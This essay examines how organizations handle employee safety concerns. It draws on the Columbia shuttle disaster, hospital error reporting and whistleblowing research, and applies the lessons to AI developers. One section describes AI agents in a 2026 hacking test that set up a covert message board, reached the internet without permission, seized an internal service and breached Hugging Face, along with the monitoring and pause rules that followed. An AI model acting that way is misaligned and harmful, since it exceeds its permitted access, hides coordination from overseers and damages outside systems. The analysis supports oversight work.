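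The engineers wanted a picture of the wing, which the military might have been able to take from the ground or from a satellite. They asked by three routes. On January 17, the head of the group that analyzed launch film asked a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. On January 21, a manager at a contractor whose employees were worried asked another NASA manager what it would take to get images. That afternoon, the Debris Assessment Team, which was studying the strike, agreed that it needed pictures. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

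The next morning, NASA asked the military to prepare to take the pictures but canceled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had been asking who wanted the images and whether there was a "requirement" for them. The managers she asked knew of no official request. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and she has said publicly that she didn't know its members wanted images.

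Nobody tested the reasons for refusing. According to notes that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". That was at least questionable, because a study done for the board after the accident concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been challenging but feasible. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tried to learn the likely quality or cost.

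When the Debris Assessment Team met again that afternoon, some members had heard that there would be no pictures. A contractor's manager had told the other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek them only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, because they couldn't reliably predict the damage without better pictures, but they couldn't cite anything that made the pictures mandatory. They needed an assessment of the damage to get the pictures that would let them make a reliable one.

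Managers did not have to meet the same standard to keep flying. The day before she stopped the request, Ham e-mailed her boss that NASA's rationale for continuing to fly after foam came off on an earlier mission "was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), another chapter of its report, that the shuttle program's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

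The engineers made mistakes too. They estimated the damage with a tool designed for debris of about three cubic inches, but the foam was, by the board's best estimate, 400 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate it. The tool predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the team discounted this because the tool usually overestimated. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations, but didn't consult more experienced colleagues. Nobody fully explained these uncertainties to the managers. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", then printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. Better-run requests might therefore not have saved the crew. But pictures could have replaced much of the guesswork, and the engineers needed the managers' help to get them.

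One lesson that NASA's Diaz Team drew from the accident was that "anomalies should be considered problems until proven otherwise." An AI developer with tens of thousands of odd incidents to review can't follow that rule literally, because it would never run another test. It could follow the rule for the few kinds of anomaly that might be catastrophic, and OpenAI has been trying to do roughly that since the summer of 2026.

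### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, staff had seen several signs of trouble. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | Not explained |
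| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about |
| July 7 | No new sign | Hacking tests resumed |
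| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity, six days after the breach had peaked | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The June decision looks terrible now, but it may have seemed reasonable at the time. The test was meant to measure how well models could hack, so an alert about hacking would have looked less strange than it would elsewhere. But the responders had also found agents passing messages to one another, which nobody had intended. OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no employee reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI brought in, examined how the models behaved, so most public information about the staff's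 decisions comes from OpenAI.

More evidence from the team that noticed the problem in May might not have helped much, because the information the company already had was scattered. The leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or see how much the agents' communication mattered. It isn't public whether the May team had told anyone outside the team, so a warning may have been lost or never sent. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but uses "should have" in a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

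Months before the models' behavior became public, two other employees did e-mail top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. They explained the hurry but not whether anyone was watching the tests. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

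In June, on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff need grounds to let an activity continue after one of the most severe alerts. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

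The 30-minute rule has a large gap because it applies only to alerts from software that reads a model's written reasoning and actions. The warning in late May came from people. For problems that employees detect, OpenAI promises only to triage and escalate them "appropriately". An evaluator who sees something as severe as a top-level alert should be able to trigger the same pause, so that OpenAI doesn't give an automated alert more weight than an employee's concern.

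Such a rule needn't be expensive. In an invented example, a developer gets 200 severe alerts a year, and its staff dismiss 180 of them within half an hour. If the other 20 each pause a test for a day at a cost of $20,000, the total is $400,000 a year. After the breach, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type and delayed other frontier research, which it says came at significant cost. However, a monitor that raises too many false alarms could make the rule unworkable.

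OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but this incident is a favorable test because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from investigating it. The next problem may look different, which is another reason to also pause work by default when a person raises a concern.

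### The Tumbler Ridge decision

Pausing a test mostly inconveniences the company, but calling the police about a ChatGPT user can hurt someone outside it, so the right default is much harder to choose in that case.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user in British Columbia who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. The authorities say the same person killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge.

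In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had examined the account and had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for going to the police. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, the means and the timing with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

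Lawsuits by victims, their families and people who were at the school give a different account, in which OpenAI's investigators did find a credible threat and recommended telling the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The 30 complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approved the decision. At least one complaint makes the claim about Altman "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it firsthand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part. No court had tested these allegations when Bond wrote.

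If OpenAI's account is right, its old threshold had the same flaw as NASA's "mandatory need". The company waited for evidence of a plan before telling the police, who were best able to look for it. Reviewers could read the conversations but, unlike the police, couldn't visit the user, talk to the family or find out whether there were guns in the house. If the lawsuits are right, the reviewers already had enough evidence and needed protection from being overruled. A written record of who decided, and why, would help in either case.

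Still, a police visit is much more intrusive than a photograph of a wing. It can frighten or endanger someone who was writing a story or venting anger, and people who fear such visits may stop telling a chatbot that they are in distress. If OpenAI referred every account with a 1% chance of leading to violence, 99 of every 100 referrals would be about someone who would not become violent. Knowing what happened in Tumbler Ridge also makes the warning look clearer than it could have looked in June 2025. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. That is a sensible step between doing nothing and calling the police, though the conversations are still the only evidence the experts have.

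### Follow-up that spares the reporter

The reporter should only have to describe what they saw and why it seemed odd. Finding the evidence is then the company's job, and one named person should own the concern until somebody resolves it. During Columbia's flight, a manager in NASA's safety office called two other safety officials about the images, including the agency's most senior one. That official deferred to the shuttle managers, and none of the safety staff tried to get the images. Each could reasonably have thought the matter belonged to someone else. At an AI company, the owner needs access to the relevant records, or the authority to get them, and shouldn't be someone who approved the decision in question. The owner also needs a deputy to cover absences.

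The owner looks into the concern first, and should go to the reporter to do so. Toyota's car factories are the classic example. A worker who notices a problem on the assembly line pulls the andon cord (or, in some plants now, presses a button), which lights up a sign showing where the worker is. A team leader walks over to help while the line keeps moving. If they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point, the line stops automatically.

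The worker doesn't have to diagnose the fault, fill in a form or find a manager. NASA's engineers had to take their concern to managers themselves. Mission managers took little part in the Debris Assessment Team's work, which is largely why Rocha sent his request through the engineering department. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that route led shuttle managers to think the request was for something the engineers wanted but didn't need. A manager who had attended the team's meeting would have known that the engineers thought they needed it.

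This is easier in a car plant than in an AI company. Faults on a car are common and often visible, the team leader is a few steps away, and most problems take minutes to fix. A concern about a model may take days to settle, but the first visit can still be quick. The owner can meet the evaluator that afternoon, look at the log, and find out which engineer could explain the command. If the report is anonymous, the owner can start with the log without seeking out the reporter.

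The company needs a default action while the facts are missing. This action, which is rarely to stop all work, should cause little disruption, be easy to reverse, and limit the harm if the concern turns out to be real.

| Concern | Default while someone checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A model tried once to copy its own files | The model runs only on machines with no route to the rest of the network | An engineer shows that the test software sent the command, or the safety team finds the cause and fixes it |
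| Test questions may have leaked into the training data | Nobody cites the score as evidence that the model is safe | A search of the training data finds no match, or the team writes new questions |
| A ten-day test ended on day six | The team runs the other four days, and the launch waits if it hasn't happened yet | The results arrive, or a named executive accepts the risk in writing |
| A filter for bioweapons requests may be off | An engineer checks it the same day and turns it on if it should be on | The engineer sees the setting |

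An executive should be able to override a default, because some defaults will be wrong, a few of them seriously. But the executive should have to give a reason and sign it. Under that rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could still have let the June test continue, but the reason would have been on record. Someone investigating on July 5 could have read it and learned about the message board.

Further contact with the reporter should be optional. The owner may want to ask which run the evaluator meant, and many people will be glad to help. Others have already said everything they know, or fear that each new message makes them easier to identify. If the reporter doesn't reply, the owner should keep investigating with whatever the company can find itself, which in this example includes a week of test logs. Closing the case for "lack of information" makes sense only after someone has searched the records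 likely to contain it.

The reporter should then get an answer with reasons. OpenAI's deadlines for misconduct reports and the monthly updates required by California's SB 53 ensure that some reporters get a response, but a reply like "we have reviewed your concern and taken appropriate action" contains nothing they can check. A useful answer about the shortened test might be: "You were right that it stopped on day six. The people who approved the launch thought it had finished. We are running the missing four days now and will have results on Friday." This answer shows the employee what the owner checked, so the employee would notice a mistake.

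Giving reasons for a refusal can also reveal misunderstandings. NASA's engineers thought the cancellation was a refusal of their own request, when it was partly a response to the separate request from Kennedy Space Center. If someone had told them, "We turned this down because nobody seems to need it", they could have replied that they needed it. According to a later NASA presentation about the accident, the denials left the team confused and "crazy rumors started".

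Hospitals have long had trouble giving staff useful feedback on the incidents they report. *Feedback from incident reporting* (Benn and colleagues, 2009) drew on descriptions of 23 reporting programs in the health care literature and interviews with 19 experts from health care and from industries such as aviation, rail and offshore production. It concluded that good feedback includes action as well as information. A hospital might reply to the person who reported a problem, act quickly on an urgent hazard, tell other staff what has changed, and improve the way people work. Visible improvements seemed important for getting people to report again. The study relied on descriptions and expert opinion, so it can't show how much extra reporting each kind of feedback produces. But its conclusion fits what Milliken and colleagues heard from employees who kept quiet because they expected nothing to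 change.

Staff who raise a concern should get an answer as well as a hearing. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff took worries about security to OpenAI's top leaders and board, starting before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Reuters' sources were five unnamed people, and the leaders may have had good reasons that the staff never heard. If so, explaining them would have taken little effort.

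Sometimes the company can't reveal everything, for example because a colleague's personnel record is private. It can still tell the reporter whether the safety problem was real and whether someone fixed it. It should also explain how a reporter who disagrees can take the concern further, possibly to a formal review panel like the ones at the nuclear regulator.

### Being fair to the people named

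A company can look into a weak concern without believing it. A 5% chance that somebody cut a test short without permission is enough to justify reading the test log, but far too little to discipline anyone. Much of the unfairness that managers fear comes from using the same standard of evidence for both decisions, so that any concern worth checking is treated as an accusation against a colleague.

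The owner can often begin without mentioning a person, for example by checking the log to see whether a test ran for ten days. If the owner needs to speak to the person who stopped the test, that person should hear what the concern is and have a chance to explain before anyone reaches a conclusion. They may have the missing fact, such as an email in which someone approved the change. Occasionally, a warning might lead someone to delete records, in which case the owner should copy the records before asking.

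If someone turns out to have done nothing wrong, the owner should tell them so, and tell everyone else who knew about the concern, because an accusation that is dropped without a conclusion can hurt a person's reputation for years. Unsubstantiated concerns shouldn't affect anyone's performance review, but the company needs some record of them, because three tests that each ended a few days early may show a pattern that one doesn't. Filing the concerns by test instead of by employee preserves most of that information without creating a secret file on anyone.

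If the company finds misconduct, the person should get the reasons in writing. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, says the company told him only verbally that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details from the public, but it could still give each researcher a letter naming the rule and what they did to break it. Without one, a person can't properly contest the decision, and colleagues can't tell what they must avoid. The three researchers wrote that staff were now "afraid to speak" up.

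The same fairness should apply to reporters. Someone who invents a concern to hurt a rival has committed misconduct, and the company can treat it that way once it has evidence that the person lied. But an honest mistake isn't misconduct. If someone reports a colleague's remark about a disabled filter, and an engineer finds that a better filter replaced it last week, neither the reporter nor the colleague has done anything wrong.

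## How to tell whether a channel works

In the earlier invented example, the company had the same 20 real problems whether staff filed 28 reports or 214, and the total was higher only because staff were readier to report. Suppose those were an AI developer's totals for the years before and after it made raising concerns easier. A board member who saw only the two totals could reasonably conclude that the company had become much more dangerous.

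The number of reports rises with both danger and trust, so it can't measure either alone. A company with 100 problems whose staff report one in ten hears about ten, the same number as a company with 20 problems whose staff report half.

Treating a high number of reports as a bad sign can do damage. As Welch and Stubben describe in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), people who hold this view have been known to change the hotline's phone number, ignore reports, or retaliate against employees who speak up, all of which lead to fewer reports.

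### Better-led hospital units recorded more drug errors

Edmondson's classic study of nursing teams, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), found more drug errors in hospital units with better leadership, although Edmondson had expected fewer.

Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. The error rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

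The table shows the correlations between error rates and two of the survey's leadership measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the eight units ranked in the same order on error rate and on the leadership measure, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Errors counted | Correlation with the nurse manager's coaching | Correlation with the nurse manager's direction setting |
|---|---|---|
| All detected errors | 0.74 | 0.74 |
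| Errors known only from voluntary reports | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Errors also found by chart review | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The two correlations in the last row were much weaker and not statistically significant. If the better-led units had made more mistakes, one would expect those correlations to be strong too, because an error can show up in a chart whether or not anyone admits to it. Harm from drugs that involved no error was unrelated to leadership, which counts against the idea that the better-led units had sicker patients.

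A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking matched the error rates closely, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

Edmondson's study shows that ranking units by recorded errors could easily put the best-led ones at the bottom. It doesn't show that open units are safer, because Edmondson couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The sample of eight units was also very small, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation of 0.55, which wasn't statistically significant.

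Openness about errors can vary within one organization. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson calls it "very much a local phenomenon" that differs between groups of 4 to 20 people in the same hospital. An AI developer that looks only at the company-wide total of reported concerns could therefore miss an evaluation team that reports none, because another team's many reports keep the total up.

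### How much reporting systems miss

To find out what a channel misses, someone has to look for problems without using the channel and then check which of them it caught. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for hospitals. It used a nationally representative sample of patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Its reviewers first identified cases of harm among these patients, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on those cases.

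*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that the systems had captured only about 14% of harmful events. Hospital administrators said that staff hadn't recognized 61% of all the events as something to report. The other 25% were kinds of events that staff commonly reported but hadn't reported this time.

About seven in ten of the missed events went unreported because nobody thought they counted as reportable. Anonymity and protection from retaliation wouldn't have helped much with those events. All the hospitals had reporting systems, and administrators said they relied heavily on them to find problems.

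The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Of 266 harm events, hospitals had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The share missed is therefore between 49% and 65%.

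In a memo from the same year, HHS OIG compares the 49% with the 86% that hospitals missed in the earlier study. Despite the drop, staff may be no more willing to report than they were in 2008, because the new figure also gives hospitals credit for harm that their other surveillance systems caught. Of the 94 events that hospitals definitely captured, reviews of medical records flagged 54% and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

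Hospitals were also no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm, so these figures don't support the idea that unreported problems are mostly trivial.

Captured problems also need to be investigated and fixed. The inspector general had enough information to trace what happened after 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

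The best-known evidence that a busy channel is good for a company comes from accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. NAVEX gave them anonymized data on more than two million reports at over 1,000 publicly traded American companies.

The study came out in 2020, but its most accessible effect sizes are from an earlier version, which Stubben and Welch summarized in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their reporting systems. If usage follows a bell curve, that is the difference between an average company and one more active than about five in six.

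| Difference at the more active company | After one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A company that would otherwise have paid $10 million in settlements over three years would pay about $8 million, which is a useful saving. The difference in the number of lawsuits is small. A company with 100 lawsuits would have about 96 a year later.

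These are correlations, and good management could explain why companies with more reports have fewer lawsuits. A company that listens to its staff probably treats them better in other ways, which gives them fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their reporting systems more tended to be more profitable, and that companies with weaker governance used theirs less. But companies with worse problems should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would push the correlation the other way. Stubben and Welch still found fewer lawsuits, so the result is at least good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign.

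The study found no link between active use of internal reporting channels and the number of reports to regulators. That should reassure executives who worry that encouraging internal reports will lead to more external ones.

Lawsuits are a poor measure of whether a channel for AI safety concerns works. An employee who was harassed can sue, but nobody can sue over a shortened safety test that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

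Another of Welch and Stubben's findings is closer to gray-area concerns. In their 2020 article, they write that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding litigation and fines. Compliance officers told them that some people send a vague report to find out who will come and talk to them, and only then explain what they know. A company that judges its channel by how complete the reports are would count these vague reports as failures.

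Stronger causal evidence is scarce because researchers can rarely study internal whistleblowing systems inside companies. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), which describes a laboratory experiment, warns that such a system can make a company where misconduct is common look compliant.

### England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians

England has tried dedicated listeners on a large scale. More than 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up guardians work in its National Health Service (NHS) and other health organizations. They take concerns in confidence and make sure that someone responds and that the person who raised the concern gets feedback. The figures here come from *Every Voice Counts* (2026), the last annual report of the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians.

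Guardians received 7,087 cases in the year to March 2018 and 38,158 in the year to March 2025. They received another 18,113 in the next six months, almost exactly as many as in the same period a year earlier. Of those 18,113 cases, 12.2% were anonymous, compared with 55% at the median organization in NAVEX's data. Hospital staff and American hotline users differ in many ways, but this gap suggests that people will give their name to a person whose job is to protect it.

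Inappropriate attitudes and behavior came up in 41.6% of cases, and patient safety or the quality of care in 17%. An AI developer that appointed a guardian should likewise expect many reports about difficult managers.

Of the 5,304 people who used the guardians and gave feedback, 74.1% said they would speak up again. But feedback covered only 29% of cases, and people who had given up on the process may not have replied. In 2.6% of cases there was a sign that someone had suffered for speaking up, though this figure probably misses harm that came later.

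The NHS also surveys its whole staff, including people who have never met a guardian, and those results are worse.

| 2025 NHS Staff Survey | Feel safe raising it | Trust the organization to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The overall score for speaking up fell from 6.45 to a five-year low of 6.37 in a year, so confidence was slipping while guardians were handling far more cases than in their early years. People may trust the guardians but distrust the managers who have to fix the problems, or they may go to a guardian because their manager didn't listen. Guardians work across the whole NHS, so there is no comparison group to show whether confidence would have fallen further without them.

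In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended that hospitals and other providers take over the national office's responsibilities. The office closed on June 30, 2026. The guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them. NHS England, the body that runs the service, says in *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* that it now supports the guardians and collects the data, while their employers are responsible for training them. The national office's separate reviews of speaking up have ended.

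Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts feared a "chilling effect" on staff. It is too early to know whether they were right, and the changes will make it harder to find out. Employers now submit the figures instead of guardians, and the national data for 2026/27 leave out primary care and independent providers. A fall in the total could therefore come from the new way of counting.

### Do internal channels endanger the people who use them?

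A channel can uncover many real problems and still be unsafe for the people who report them. Some whistleblower advocates think internal channels generally are. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to avoid them in most cases, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. The center's reason, as quoted by AIWI, is that those lawyers must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

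The main statistic behind this view is that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. It comes from a working paper by Stephen Kohn, the center's chairman, and legal staff at the whistleblower law firm where he is a founding partner. According to the firm's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures*, they examined eight years of cases under Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the two main laws that protect people who report securities fraud. In its summary of Kohn's *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections* (2024), the firm goes further and claims that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation" than people who go to the government.

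The 90% figure can't show whether reporting internally is riskier than going straight to the government. Suppose 900 people report to their company, 100 go straight to the government, and one in ten of each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters then make up 90 of the 100 retaliation cases, although both groups face the same risk. Comparing the risks requires knowing what share of all reporters go to their company first.

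| Share of all reporters who go to the company first | Their risk of retaliation compared with other reporters, if they make up 90% of cases |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as high |
| 98% | About a fifth as high |

The true share of whistleblowers who report internally is probably high. In comments on a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, published by the National Whistleblower Center, Kohn said that the "overwhelming majority" of whistleblowers report to their managers and internal compliance programs. A journalist reports in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all the whistleblowers who came to the press had already tried an official channel and failed.

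Two figures from AIWI don't reliably show how much more likely internal reporters are to face retaliation. Among people in successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, 75% had reported internally first, compared with 95% in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If 75% were the right share for all reporters, the internal ones would face more than six times the risk of the others. But 75% is almost certainly too low, because it covers only people who eventually went to the SEC and leaves out anyone who told a manager, saw the problem fixed and went back to work.

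Internal reporting could still be riskier than outside reporting, because an outside report may stay secret for longer and managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about. Court cases are also a poor guide to how often retaliation happens, because many people who suffer it never sue and the law determines who can. Nobody seems to have the data to settle which kind of reporting is riskier.

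The figure is much better evidence for the reform Kohn wants, which would restore the Dodd-Frank protection that internal reporters lost in the 2018 ruling. If most victims of retaliation reported internally, a law that leaves out internal reporters will miss many of the people who need it, however likely any one of them is to face retaliation.

The center's advice makes sense for someone with documents showing that executives are hiding a crime, but it fits gray-area concerns badly. A regulator can't easily check whether a bioweapons filter is on, and probably wouldn't try based on a remark over lunch, but an engineer inside the company could. An employee can ask an ordinary technical question inside the company, but should see an independent lawyer before accusing a senior executive.

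AIWI suggests that employees first consider whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem. If senior managers already know about it and profit from it, telling them achieves little and may be dangerous. Employees can also look at how the company has treated others who spoke up, and at how independent the recipient is from management and Legal.

A developer could answer much of this objection with its own records. Suppose 60 people raise concerns in a year and 12 of them, or 20%, get a lower performance rating at the next review. That means little if 20% of comparable colleagues who raised nothing were also marked down. If only 5% were, the company has a serious problem. The comparison should include people who only asked a question.

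### Measures a developer could publish

The time to a first answer, not counting automatic acknowledgments, is the easiest measure to collect. The company should give the figure for the slowest tenth as well as the median, which may not show the worst delays. The share of concerns answered before the company made the decision they were about is an even more useful measure.

The share of informal inquiries resolved would show whether questions get lost. An inquiry should count as resolved only when someone has checked the facts and the person who asked has had a chance to object. In the earlier example, accepting questions was worthwhile only if recipients lost fewer than 56% of the questions that pointed to real problems, and a company that doesn't log questions can't know whether it loses more than that. The number of inquiries matters too. In the data for NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and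 Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025), only 8% of reports were inquiries and the rest were allegations. If a developer's share of inquiries is similarly low, unsure employees are probably taking their questions elsewhere or keeping them to themselves.

Asking reporters whether they would report again taklittle effort, and the result can be roughly compared with the English figure of 74.1%. The company should include reporters who have since left and give the response rate alongside the result. It should also ask all staff the two NHS questions, on whether they feel safe raising concerns and whether they expect action, because a survey of reporters misses people who were too frightened or discouraged to report.

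#### Planted test reports

A company can also check its channel by submitting test concerns. Soltes did this from outside in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), later published in a journal as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). Soltes sent four inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies, asking for guidance about possible misconduct involving manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

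One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced messages, or a link to the wrong page. An employee who runs into one of these may never try again, and the company will see only that it had no reports. But more than 90% of companies answered promptly.

A prompt answer can still be bad. Most companies asked for more detail before giving advice, but in the bribery case, some of those that Soltes predicted would have weak internal controls asked no questions and said it was fine to go ahead.

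Soltes could see only the replies, but a developer can follow a planted concern all the way through. For example, it could switch off a filter on a particular test server, submit a secondhand remark that the filter is off there, and see whether anyone finds the problem. The test shouldn't accuse a real person, and somebody senior should know about it and be able to stop it. Staff should know that such tests happen. Because a reviewer could mistake a real report for a drill, reviewers must treat every report as real until told otherwise.

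A few tests can show that a channel is broken, but they can't prove that it works. Recipients who handle ten planted reports correctly could still be mishandling about one in four reports, because a channel with a 26% failure rate passes ten tests in a row about 5% of the time.

#### Problems that someone had already noticed

Whenever a serious problem comes to light outside the channel, the company can ask who had noticed it earlier and what they did. This is probably both the most informative measure and the most uncomfortable. The inspector general did something similar with hospitals. It can distinguish failures that a count of reports lumps together.

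Suppose a developer finds 30 serious problems in a year through audits, monitoring and accidents. Nobody had noticed 12 of them, which calls for better testing. Staff had noticed another 12 but said nothing, which calls for a channel that people are willing to use. Staff had reported the remaining 6, but the company hadn't fixed them, which calls for recipients who act. Staff had therefore reported only 6 of the 18 problems they noticed.

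The third group can be expensive. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, which used to receive more than 100 fraud allegations a year on its hotline without adequately investigating them. A count of reports would have suggested that the hotline was working. One investigation turned up more than seven calls, going back two years, that could have exposed a theft scheme much earlier. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, but the loss might have been $7,000 if someone had followed up the first call.

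Hindsight makes this measure imprecise, because people who know how things turned out will remember being more suspicious than they were. Dated logs and messages help show what they suspected at the time. People also need a promise that they won't be punished for admitting they noticed something and kept quiet, or it will look as if nobody did.

### What developers publish now

No frontier developer appears to publish any of these measures regularly. AIWI calls publishing the policy itself "Level 1" transparency and publishing its usage and outcomes "Level 2". In December 2025, it noted that no AI company had reached Level 2.

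Anthropic has come closest to showing whether its channel works. Its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to ongoing monitoring and to internal and external reviews, though it gave no details of what it would measure. It has also informally shared some information about use of the channel in a review with METR. In January 2026, AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about performance indicators or public reporting on the channel. One AI company responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter, but AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company to Transformer.

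Without these figures, outsiders have to judge companies by what reaches the press. The Future of Life Institute lists known whistleblowing and retaliation incidents in its comparison of AI developers. It lists none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, which could mean that staff there have no complaints or that they don't dare to make any.

Large developers covered by SB 53 already have to compile some of this information for their directors every quarter, so publishing annual totals would take little extra work. Small numbers could identify people, so a company with only three reports about one team should combine them with others. Companies should also publish the measures together, since a short median reply time means much less if most of the problems that surfaced later had already been reported to someone.
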